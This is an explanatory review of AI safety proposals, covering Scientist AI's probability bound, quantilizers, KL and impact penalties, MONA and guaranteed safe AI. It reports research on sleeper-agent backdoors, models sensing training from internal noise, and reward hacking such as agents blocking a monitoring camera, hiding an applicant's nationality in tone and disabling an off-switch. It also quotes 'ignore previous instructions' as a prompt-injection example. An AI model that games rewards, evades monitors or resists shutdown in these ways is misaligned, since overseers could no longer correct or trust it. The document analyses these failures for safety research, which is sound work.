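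Training begins with random weights. Imagine sorting all the predictors that random weights could produce into bands, so that those in each band are about equally far from the posterior. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous fraction within a band. At every step of training,

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

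To get the total chance of danger, we multiply the chance that training is in each band by the dangerous fraction there, then add up the results. In every band, that fraction began at no more than R_shell, and training multiplied it by at most C_bad. The chances of being in the different bands add up to one, so the total can't exceed C_bad × R_shell.

Suppose that at most one predictor in a trillion is dangerous in any band, so R_shell is 10⁻¹², and that training makes dangerous predictors up to 10,000 times as common, so C_bad is 10⁴. The chance of getting a dangerous one is then at most 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million. But if C_bad is 10¹², the bound is 1, which rules nothing out. The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite, so its practical value depends on the size of the two numbers, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can compute either one directly.

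The argument that R_shell is small relies on coordinated errors being rare. In one example, the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm to 100 users requires 100 wrong safety judgements for each user. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error and the errors are independent, only a fraction 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of predictors make all 10,000 errors. Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative, and their theorem does not assume independence. But the figure depends heavily on independence, because a single mistaken rule, such as treating flattery as harmless, could cause thousands of these errors together. If one predictor in a million had that rule, and the rule was enough to cause the harm, the fraction of predictors causing it would be at least 10⁻⁶.

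Random sampling can't show whether R_shell is small, because a network with random weights almost never predicts well, and no feasible sample would reach the accuracy at which training is supposed to end. The paper instead suggests searching for dangerous predictors within narrow bands of accuracy. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it.

The argument for a small C_bad is that nothing in the training signal directly favours dangerous predictors. Training could favour them only if being dangerous happened to correlate with something that affects that signal. Researchers could look for such correlations by checking whether training gradients (the directions in which training adjusts the weights) differ between harmless and dangerous predictors of equal accuracy.

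| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved from the definitions |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, given a finite C_bad |
| R_shell is small for the harms that matter | Argued informally; not established for any specific harm |
| C_bad is small | Argued from the absence of a reward for consequences |
| A system using the exact posterior would itself be safe enough | Assumed; designers must check it for each use |
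| The trained predictor comes close to the posterior on the questions people ask | Assumed, given enough computation |
| Statements in factual syntax mean what people take them to mean | Assumed, given enough data |

The fifth row is hard to satisfy because the guardrail checks one answer at a time, and small increases in risk can accumulate. If 100 answers each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.1 and these increases are additive, a risk of one in a million becomes about 2 percent. The posterior may also give a hazard too little probability because the data contain no sign of it. The predictor would then not count as dangerous under the theorem, which defines danger by the posterior rather than by what would actually happen.

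LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the statement that accompanied the paper, fairly describes the result as "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee". Bengio made a stronger claim in April, telling 80,000 Hours that the guarantee covers anything a randomly initialised network could do only with incredible luck. This would follow from the result only if C_bad were known to be small.

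### Goals that arise inside the network

A learned optimiser is a goal-seeking process that arises inside a trained model without anyone specifying it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, analysed this possibility and called such a process a mesa-optimiser. A network that learns to predict chess games, for example, might develop a search for good moves, because strong players search for them. That search would only model the players. The danger would be a process that had a goal about the outside world, predicted accurately during training, and pursued its goal afterwards.

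Bengio and colleagues reply that their bound does not depend on why a predictor is dangerous. A learned optimiser could do serious harm only by misjudging many safety questions in a coordinated way. The training penalty includes such errors, and nothing in training rewards them. The predictor also has no memory between questions, so a long-running plan is harder to sustain.

The point about memory is weaker than it seems, because a network that always understated the danger of copying model weights would be consistent across a million questions without remembering any of them. The penalty protects better, since the design gives safety questions substantial weight in training and a broad bias of this kind would raise the penalty noticeably. It would not detect a bias confined to situations that training never covered, like the backdoors that survived safety training in the 2024 study by Hubinger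 and colleagues. Researchers planted those backdoors deliberately, whereas one in Scientist AI would have to arise without any reward for it. That gives some reason to expect fewer learned optimisers than reinforcement learning would produce, but not to expect any particular C_bad, especially if a general-purpose search turns out to be an efficient way to predict the world.

A learned optimiser that behaved well only during training would need some way to recognise training. A LawZero experiment from 2026 suggests one. According to LawZero's *Research* page, Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen language models, with between 8 and 32 billion weights, while the models processed one chosen sentence. They either switched off part of the activity, as the training technique dropout does, or added random noise, as developers sometimes do when a model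 is in use. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. All the models detected and located the disturbance easily, often with perfect accuracy.

The models could also learn from examples in the prompt to tell the two disturbances apart. One model, Qwen3-32B, could do this to some extent without examples. Its accuracy rose with the strength of the disturbance and fell when the researchers gave it examples with the labels swapped, which suggests that it already associated each disturbance with the right name. A model might therefore be able to recognise training from its own internal activity, even if developers made the text it saw look exactly like ordinary use. The experiment used ordinary language models, so it does not test the Scientist AI design, but it weakens any safety argument that relies on a model being unable to tell when it is in training.

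### Beliefs the predictor does not report

A model may also contain information that its answers leave out. In the herbal extract case, the network's internal activity might reflect signs of fraud in the trial data, while its answer repeats what a respectable doctor would say. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. The problem is difficult because developers can train a model to match human judgements but have no labels for information that only the model has.

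Scientist AI deals with part of the problem by putting the hidden causes into words. A user can ask about the extract in factual syntax, without asking what anyone would say about it, and can read the explainer's reasons. Those reasons affect the final probability, and training penalises them if their probabilities are inconsistent, which discourages reasons that only sound good. Bengio and colleagues concede that the network may still hold beliefs that it cannot express as statements, but they argue that their safety bound holds without a full solution. Their argument therefore depends again on R_shell and C_bad.

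Even for beliefs the predictor can express, it might learn to interpret factual syntax as "what a careful expert would conclude" instead of "what is true". Training can separate the two meanings only if it includes cases where they differ. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies a similar ambiguity in probes, small classifiers that researchers fit to a model's internal activity.

The model in this study has a secret bit and plays a game in which it should tell allies the truth and deceive rivals. With allies, the secret and the answer always match, so a probe fitted only to those rounds may be tracking either one. Adding labelled rounds with rivals rules out a probe that tracks only the answer, but doesn't identify one internal signal as representing the truth.

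Mathematics, program outputs and measurements supply Scientist AI with many cases in which experts turned out to be wrong, but history and psychology supply few. The paper argues that truth is still the simpler explanation, because one fact about a herbal extract can account for what many people say about it, while a theory made only of opinions has to explain each opinion separately. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) offers some support from experiments on very small networks. Each training text contained two statements that were either both true or both false, so a network that recognised a false first statement could predict the second one better. The networks did learn to separate true from false. But the experimenters had designed the texts so that the truth of the first statement always matched that of the second, and truth predicts what people write on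 a herbal medicine forum much less reliably. A widely shared falsehood can also be a simple explanation for many texts.

### Who sorts facts from claims?

All of this depends on contextualisation, for which the paper gives requirements but no finished algorithm. Bengio and colleagues reply that the process can be cautious, treating almost everything as a claim, flagging suspicious observations, and leaving the predictor to express uncertainty where the meaning is unclear. An interviewer at 80,000 Hours suggested that existing language models could label who said what and, with some human oversight, produce a conservative set of verified facts, and Bengio said that this was the plan.

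Current models seem well able to label speakers and dates. Deciding what counts as a fact is harder, because errors there are nearly impossible to correct. The posterior gives a factual record a probability of one, and Bayes' rule never lowers that probability, whatever evidence comes later. If invented blood pressure readings were entered as measurements, the predictor would have to explain them as real. Using a language model as the labeller would also let its trained values influence data that were supposed to be free of them. Treating nearly everything as a claim limits this damage, but it leaves fewer facts from which the predictor can learn what factual syntax means.

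### Objections from outside, and what the paper leaves out

*Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a forum post about the 2025 proposal, argues that a system which only observes cannot learn what causes what. For example, people who buy a health extract may also exercise more, and no amount of sales records would separate the effects of the extract from those of exercise. A commenter replied that causes usually come before effects and that people mostly use causal language correctly. The author answered that such a system would be an index of human knowledge, not a scientist.

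The objection holds for passive observation, but a predictor can also learn from records of experiments in which other people intervened, such as randomised trials. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the data could include what happened when any agent acted, and that the predictor could estimate which new experiment would be most informative, though someone would still have to carry it out.

The same post warns that training on human text brings back the problem of a model that can play a malicious character, and that an answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building a dangerous agent. Contextualisation directly addresses the first problem, if it works, and the guardrail addresses the second, if it detects the danger. *AI Safety* (2026) is more favourable and treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger arrangement that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

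Some such arrangement would be necessary, because the paper's safety argument leaves out several kinds of harm:

- Misuse: a person may put honest predictions to a harmful purpose.
- Honest mistakes: the predictor may miss a danger because it lacks data or computing power.
- Prompt injection: an attacker may hide instructions in text that the system reads. Contextualisation should help, since "ignore previous instructions" would become a record that someone wrote those words, but the paper does not prove that it does.
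- Manipulated data: an attacker may choose the training records so that even the exact posterior leads to harm.
- Combinations: the guarantee covers one predictor, and not several that interact or an agent built on top of one.

### From predictor to agent

LawZero plans to use the predictor first as a guardrail for other companies' agents. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that LawZero aims to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components.

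Bengio told 80,000 Hours about two kinds of planned experiment. One is to train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion weights, from scratch. The other is to take a capable existing model and continue its training with the Scientist AI objective and rewritten data, to see whether it becomes less deceptive without becoming less capable. The second is cheaper but gives up the mathematical guarantee, which requires training from scratch. The paper adds tests of how the predictor handles meaning, such as whether it gives consistent answers to paraphrases and distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X". These tests would be informative even in a small model, because a failure would undermine the assumptions that the rest of the approach depends on.

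The longer-term plan is to turn the predictor into an agent. For each possible action, the system would estimate how likely the action is to achieve the user's goal while also meeting a safety goal, then choose one that scores well. According to a summary by the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, Bengio believes this can preserve the safety guarantees, which would remove what had been the biggest practical objection to the design, that people want agents.

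Choosing actions creates a problem that answering questions does not, because a program searching for the best plan can find the guardrail's rare mistakes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in a million. If someone proposes ten harmful plans, the guardrail will almost certainly reject them all. But a program that searches through ten million harmful plans will find about ten that pass, and if those plans serve its goal best, it will choose one of them. Bengio compares this to a jailbreak, in which a user finds a prompt that gets past a model's safety training.

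Bengio proposes training one network to both choose actions and judge their harm. The network would also estimate how reliable its judgements are, and the system would avoid actions whose harm estimates were unreliable. This could work if the network is uncertain where it is wrong. A confident error would still get through, and a stronger search would be more likely to find it. The July paper leaves agents to future work and warns that training the predictor itself on the results of its actions would bring back the selection pressure the design is meant to remove.

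## Can an agent be made safe by limiting how hard it optimises or how much it changes?

The more plans an agent searches through, the more likely it is to find one that its guardrail wrongly approves. More searching also makes it more likely to exploit flaws in its goal, because people express the goal as a score that always leaves out something they care about. An agent scored on reducing a server bill, for example, may switch off every server if it searches thoroughly. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets a high score in a way its designers would not have wanted.

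Some designs keep the flawed score but limit how far the agent can optimise it. They still produce an agent with a goal, which Scientist AI in its first form does not.

### Choosing at random from the best plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one such agent in a paper for a 2016 workshop and called it a quantilizer. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), it needs a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some source that people trust. For the server bill, this could be how likely a company's engineers are to propose each plan. The agent then works as follows:

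1. It ranks the plans by their expected score.
2. It keeps the top fraction *q*, measured by probability under the base distribution.
3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

If *q* is 0.01 and the agent draws 1,000 plans from the base distribution, it picks one of the best ten at random. An ordinary maximiser would take the best plan it could find anywhere.

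The safety argument rests on how much more likely any plan can become. A plan in the top fraction becomes 1/*q* times as likely as before, and the agent never chooses the others. Write γ(*a*) for the base probability of plan *a*, Q(*a*) for the quantilizer's probability and *h*(*a*) for the harm the plan does, which can't be negative. Since Q(*a*) is never more than γ(*a*)/*q*,

expected harm = Σ Q(*a*) *h*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ γ(*a*) *h*(*a*).

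The last sum is the expected harm of the base distribution. If a disaster counts as a harm of 1 and everything else as 0, expected harm is the chance of a disaster. If the engineers' plans carry a risk of 10⁻⁶, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 carries a risk of at most 10⁻⁴. The risk is that high only if every disastrous plan is among the top 1 percent.

The bound does not depend on the score, so it holds however badly the designers chose their goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, which is probably safe even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten. MIRI adds that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with the same limit on harm. An old objection to agents that merely look for a good enough plan is that the easiest such plan might be to build a second agent that maximises the score. A quantilizer would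 rarely do this, because few engineers would do it to trim a server bill.

The limit applies to good plans as well. If one engineer in a million would think of a brilliant plan, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 chooses it at most once in 10,000 attempts on average. The base distribution also has to be very safe. If the engineers' own plans cause a disaster 1 percent of the time, the upper bound on the quantilizer's chance of disaster is 100 percent.

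A more serious problem arises when the agent chooses repeatedly. If it quantilizes separately at each of five steps, each step can multiply the probability of a choice by 100, so the probability of a particular sequence can grow by a factor of 100⁵, or 10¹⁰. With a base risk of 10⁻⁶, the bound becomes 10⁴, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

This weakness in the proof reflects a real risk. Suppose a disaster requires five particular choices in a row, and an engineer would make each of them about 6 percent of the time. The engineer's risk is then roughly one in a million. If those choices have the best scores, they fill the top 1 percent at every step, and the quantilizer makes all five with certainty. To limit the total increase in risk to a factor of 100, it would have to choose from the top 40 percent at each step, which is hardly optimising. Choosing a complete five-step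 plan at the start would keep the original bound. But people would then have to supply a trusted distribution over whole plans, including how each plan would respond to surprises.

*Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted distributions could come from. A proponent of risk-averse AI, a related idea, also called how to train a quantilizer an open problem in the comments on Forethought's newsletter. The obvious source of a base distribution is a model trained to imitate people.

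### Staying close to an imitator

Developers have long used a softer version of this limit when they train language models by reinforcement learning. They subtract a penalty from the reward if the model moves too far from the version that only imitated text. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new model π and a base model β, it is

KL(π ‖ β) = Σ π(*a*) ln [π(*a*) / β(*a*)],

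in units called nats. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from its base distribution. If the base model never takes an action, the penalty for taking it is infinite, which seems to be just what a safety limit needs.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that keeping an agent close to a model of people may not keep it close to the people themselves, because the model may differ from them. Suppose engineers never delete the backups, but a model trained on only some of their work assigns deletion a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that deletes the backups one time in a thousand is at zero distance from the model, even though its distance from the engineers is infinite.

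Their argument has four steps:

1. In a new situation, a careful imitator has to give some probability to actions that people would never take, because it can't rule them out.
2. An agent trained by reinforcement learning can find those actions and make them much more likely.
3. Behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward has a short description, such as "do whatever makes the reward largest".
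4. A careful imitator is especially reluctant to rule out behaviour with a short description.

They proved a theorem for an idealised imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of what people do and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that describes people well, there is another that behaves identically until something unprecedented happens and then pursues the reward. Until that event, both programs fit the data equally well. If the second program is 20 bits longer, its weight stays at about a millionth (2⁻²⁰) of the first one's. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then pursue the reward for any length of time, with a one-off penalty of about 20 bits (14 nats).

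More training data hardly helps, because it only makes simple unprecedented events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues proved that this happens extremely slowly. They compare it to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after enormous amounts of training.

They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent played a teacher in a chat with Mixtral as the student, and it earned a reward when a small classifier judged the student's replies to be positive in tone. Over a whole conversation of 256 tokens (word fragments), the teacher could move only 10 or 20 nats away from the original Mixtral.

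When allowed a distance of 20 nats from the original model, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the classifier scored as neutral, and this reliably earned half the maximum reward. The teacher used most of its allowance early on to establish the silence. Staying silent after that used little more, because the original model predicted further silence. With 10 nats, the teacher did this less consistently. A distance of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the 20-nat teacher to the original model in only 11 percent of pairs, and the 10-nat teacher in 15 percent.

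The experiment supports three of the four steps. It doesn't test the claim that near-maximal reward has a short description, because silence is simple for other reasons. The result was bad, but it wasn't the failure described by the researchers' theorem, which they say current systems were too weak to show. The experiment does show that behaviour can change completely while the average distance per word stays small, so developers who track only the average would miss the change.

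Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the people gives it. Suppose three models remain plausible:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resize a server | 70% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Switch it off overnight | 30% | 38% | 20% | 20% |
| Delete the backups | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

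The last column adds up to 80 percent, and the system asks a person for help the other 20 percent of the time. If one of the models is correct, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people would, so staying close to it is at least as strict as staying close to them. In theory the requests for help become rare over time. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, though they hesitate to endorse this where a mistake could be catastrophic.

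Later work has built pessimism into the reward model or found new faults in the KL penalty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model, which predicts human ratings, to give low scores to unfamiliar answers. In its tests, models trained on these scores did better without the KL penalty than with it. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) cites a 2024 result by Kwa and colleagues that the penalty can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few answers are enormously overrated. For example, raising the probability of such an answer from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds only about 0.013 nats to the KL divergence. If the answer is overrated by a million points, the average reward rises by about a thousand, though the other answers are no better.

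A stricter penalty can stop reward hacking, but it may do so by preventing the model from learning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model learned to exploit its grader in 49.8 percent of cases under one type of prompt. A larger KL penalty suppressed this, but accuracy then stayed within three points of the untrained model's. Some developers have dropped the penalty altogether, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites the language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind expects weaker optimisation in general to reduce performance too much, because it restricts good planning as much as bad.

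### Making the agent pay for change

An impact penalty lowers an agent's score when the agent alters its surroundings, but doesn't limit how hard it searches. Permissions enforced by code can forbid a change that someone thought of, such as deleting backups, while an impact penalty is meant to discourage changes that nobody listed.

The difficulty is to measure change in a way that ignores trivial effects. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed measuring how an action alters what the agent could still achieve. A broken vase matters because it interferes with every goal that involves the vase. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it never has to pursue. For each goal *i*, Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the most the agent could expect to score on that goal after taking action *a* in situation *s*. If ∅ means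 doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

R(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ |Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − Q*ᵢ*(*s*, ∅)| / Σ Q*ᵢ*(*s*, ∅).

The number λ scales the penalty for change. For example, a robot on a small grid earns 1 point for reaching the exit, but a crate blocks its way. The robot can push the crate down into a corner, where it will be stuck permanently, or to the right, where the robot could later retrieve it. The two auxiliary goals are to have the crate back on its first square and to stand by the window. Suppose that after doing nothing the robot could score 10 on each.

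| Action | Crate goal | Window goal | Change ÷ total | Penalty if λ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Push the crate right | 9 | 10 | 1/20 | 0.03 |
| Push the crate into the corner | 0 | 10 | 10/20 | 0.34 |

If we ignore the small penalties for other steps, the robot ends with 0.97 points if it pushes the crate right and 0.66 if it wedges it in the corner. It therefore pushes the crate right, which is reversible, without being told that crates matter.

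The auxiliary goals can even be random. In a similar grid, five random goals were enough to protect the crate. Turner and colleagues suggest this works because an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many, including the one the designers failed to write down.

The penalty counts gains in what the agent can achieve as well as losses. Disabling its own off-switch counts as a gain, because the agent can achieve almost nothing once it is off. Versions that penalised only losses let the agent disable the switch.

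### Compared with what?

Every measure of change needs a baseline, a description of how things would be without the change. One natural baseline is the starting state, but using it penalises the agent for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. In one test, this penalty gave the agent a reason to stop a pallet that was moving towards a person, when it should have left the pallet alone.

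The agent could instead compare the present with a world in which it had never acted. In another test, an agent using this comparison earned a point for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counted as a change for as long as it stayed intact. After collecting the point, the agent put the vase back on the belt so that it would break and no longer count as a change.

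Turner and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that one moment. The agent is penalised for the rescue once and has no reason to undo it. However, this baseline also gives the agent no reason to undo its mistakes. If it has left a tap running, doing nothing means letting the water run, so turning off the tap counts as a change.

Comparing a single step can also miss delayed effects. In the off-switch test, the agent would shut down unless it disabled the switch within two steps. Disabling it on the first step barely differed from waiting, because the agent could still disable it on the second. The penalty was 1, whereas a comparison with being switched off would have given 250. The researchers corrected this by having the agent predict what would follow over nine steps. The agent then passed all five of their tests, while an ordinary agent failed three. But the method's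 safety then depends on how accurate those predictions are.

Some tasks require large changes. If a company asks an agent to move all its servers to another country, the penalty for the move may outweigh the reward, in which case the agent will do nothing. The designers can lower λ until the move is worthwhile, but this also reduces the penalty for deleting the backups, because the formula treats changes they asked for and changes they overlooked in the same way. Even in the small grids, setting λ above 1 kept the agent from reaching the exit, because reaching it ended the episode and with it any chance of achieving the auxiliary goals.

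### From small grids to language-model agents

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried the method in SafeLife, a much larger test world. SafeLife's levels are based on Conway's Game of Life (*SafeLife 1.0*, 2019). Cells on a grid appear, survive or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earned rewards for creating or removing certain cells, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green patterns that did not affect its reward. They used one auxiliary goal, a single number that a neural network had learned to compute from images of the grid. The table compares the agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

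| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | Slightly higher | 28% |
| Create cells, many green patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove cells | About the same | About 75% |

The penalty reduced side effects in every task and lowered reward in only one. A cruder penalty on every changed cell reduced side effects more when nothing but the agent changed the world, but that agent usually earned no reward when cells appeared at random. Researchers do not fully understand why the subtler penalty works. They were surprised that adding auxiliary goals made it perform worse, and a high enough λ made the agent stop moving. The researchers also tested the agents on the same levels used for training, and side effects tended to increase with the number of levels.

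*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to agents built from language models. It replaces the auxiliary goals, whose values are hard to compute, with scores from several smaller models. Each model scores the proposed action and a cautious alternative, and the penalty is the sum of the differences. The method also adjusts λ after each step. If the target is a violation in 5 percent of steps, each violation raises λ by 0.095 and each clean step lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen clean steps therefore offset one violation, which holds the long-run violation rate at about 5 percent.

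They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which people have labelled unethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did the scoring. In one game, with a target of 15 percent, violations fell from 21.5 to 12.7 percent with no loss of reward. With a target of 5 percent, violations fell to 6.2 percent and the average reward dropped from 54 to 39.5.

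The method still needs a cautious alternative that does no harm. The games have no option to do nothing, so the researchers used the choice with the fewest violations. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is also a poor fit for very rare catastrophes, because it learns from violations and raises λ only after observing one.

### Rewarding a step before its results are known

Some of the most worrying hacks take several steps. An agent might first weaken the test of its work and then do the work badly. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it credits the first step with the rewards that follow. At time *t*, the agent learns to maximise

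*r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …,

where *r* is the reward at each step and γ, here a number no greater than 1, discounts later ones. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed training the agent to maximise only

*r*ₜ + *A*ₜ.

The approval *A*ₜ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be, made without seeing what the step leads to. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The training is short-sighted, and the overseer supplies the foresight. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose individual steps look sensible in advance. If weakening the test doesn't look useful to the overseer, the agent has no reason to learn to do it, even if the overseer would never have noticed the trick.

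The rule resembles consequence-invariant training but is looser, since the agent may still learn from the immediate result of each step. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, tested it in three settings:

- **Writing code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training it learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured reward was high and its code was poor. With MONA its measured reward was lower, but it did better on a separate set of good tests.
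- **Judging loans.** A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the basis of the rewritten text. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. With MONA it reached about the best score possible without using nationality.
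- **Pushing boxes.** An agent on a grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, watched by a camera that ended the episode. With ordinary training it blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes. With MONA it pushed in one.

These tasks are small and artificial. The two with language models had only two steps each, and in the coding task the researchers had to tell the model it was a bad programmer to leave it something to learn. Still, the agents received the same feedback under both methods, so the difference came from how far into the future each method optimised.

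How the overseer arrives at its approval matters a great deal. In a variant of the loan task, a fixed copy of the decision-maker finished each case, and its result served as the approval. The model again learned to hide the nationality in its tone. If the overseer waits to see the outcome before approving, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again.

MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step. In the coding task, the model could still write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. An agent can also gain reward by persuading the overseer that a bad step is good. The designers therefore have to make each step small enough that the overseer can judge it and that it can't do unacceptable damage by itself. Removing the reward for a hack doesn't guarantee good behaviour either, because a learned optimiser could pursue a hack that training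 never encouraged.

MONA loses performance because it rules out good plans that nobody understands along with bad ones. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, known as Move 37, that experts first took for a blunder. An overseer would not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose failures people could mostly detect and correct. They expect it to become useful when people can no longer do so, or earlier if someone can't tolerate even a few disguised failures.

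*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists the idea among the remedies for agents. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to the box-pushing task. In results released with the original paper, agents hacked the reward in 91.5 percent of cases with ordinary training and never with MONA, which produced the intended behaviour 99.9 percent of the time. Those agents had a perfect overseer, computed from the correct solution. Heath replaced it with simple classifiers trained on examples of good and bad behaviour. The best of the resulting agents never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time.

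This is not evidence that a learned overseer is safe because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The new agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most versions only once. With more training, the agents might have learned the task or rediscovered the hack. Whether a learned overseer is safe matters because no real project has a perfect overseer.

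### What people have to supply

Each of these limits replaces the problem of writing a perfect goal with a request for something else.

| Limit | What people supply | Example where they can | Example where they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizing, or staying close to an imitator | A safe distribution of actions | Routine server maintenance, with years of records | A kind of failure that no engineer has seen |
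| Impact penalty | A harmless baseline | A robot that can stop where it is | A surgical robot halfway through an operation |
| MONA | An overseer who can judge each step in advance | Reviewing a small change to a program | Judging a move like AlphaGo's |

The baseline is often the easiest to supply, because for many tasks people already know whether it is safe to stop. It is also the least informative, because it describes only what happens if the agent does nothing. A base distribution contains much more information about what people find acceptable, but a mistake in it can stay hidden until an unprecedented event, when the agent may exploit the mistake. An overseer can take new circumstances into account, but must judge an enormous number of steps during training. If a model judges them instead, the safety claim also depends on that model's trained values.

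For routine work, people can often supply all three, and a developer could combine the methods. An agent could draw its plans from engineers' past work, be penalised for large changes and learn only from approval given in advance. The combination would be weakest on work that people have never done and can't easily judge, which is where a more capable agent would be most valuable.

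## Can an AI's actions be proved safe before they are carried out?

Limits on an agent's search also rule out some excellent plans. Guaranteed safe AI leaves the search unrestricted, but lets a plan take effect only after a separate program has checked a proof that the plan meets a stated safety requirement.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defined the approach. Its 17 co-authors include Bengio and Nora Ammann, who now runs the British government's programme in this area. They argue that tests alone cannot give enough confidence in AI whose failures could be catastrophic, and they compare current practice with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges from the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once civil engineers better understood why bridges stand up, the failure rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade. Test results can also go out of date.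 For example, a self-driving car might cover a million miles safely, but other drivers might then get used to it and drive more aggressively around it.

### One proposed action on a power grid

Besides the AI itself, the design has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect their surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
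- a verifier, which checks whether a proposed action meets the specification according to the world model.

Together they form what researchers call a gatekeeper.

Suppose an AI manages a town's electricity. A gas plant in the town produces 60 megawatts, and a transmission line that can safely carry 50 megawatts brings in the rest. The AI proposes to cut the plant's output to 55 megawatts for the next 15 minutes to save fuel.

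The world model for this decision has two parts. The load on the line equals the town's demand minus the plant's output, and demand over the next 15 minutes will stay between 80 and 100 megawatts. The safety specification is that the line never carries more than 50 megawatts. The AI submits its plan with a proof:

line load = demand − 55 ≤ 100 − 55 = 45 ≤ 50.

The verifier checks each step, and the plan goes ahead. If the AI had proposed 45 megawatts, the load could have reached 55. No valid proof would exist, so the plant would stay at 60.

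A national grid has thousands of power lines, and proofs about it would be far longer, but checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The AI supplies a proof certificate, which a small trusted program can check. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a few hundred lines of code are enough for such a program. Nobody has to understand or trust the AI, because its plan must pass the check even if the AI is an enormous neural network that learned bad values in training.

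People still have to trust the world model and the specification. If a cold spell pushed demand to 110 megawatts, the line would carry 55 megawatts and overheat, even though every step of the proof was correct. The specification might also leave something out, such as the voltage at the hospital.

Unlike a reward, a safety specification must be something the AI can satisfy completely. Loads of 45 and 30 megawatts both meet the specification, so the AI gains nothing by pushing the load lower. Dalrymple and colleagues require specifications to be fully satisfiable in order to reduce the pressure that leads to reward hacking. The AI may still be optimising something else, in this case the fuel bill, which will push it towards the limit of what the specification allows.

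### How much rigour a guarantee needs

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The levels for different components are not equivalent.

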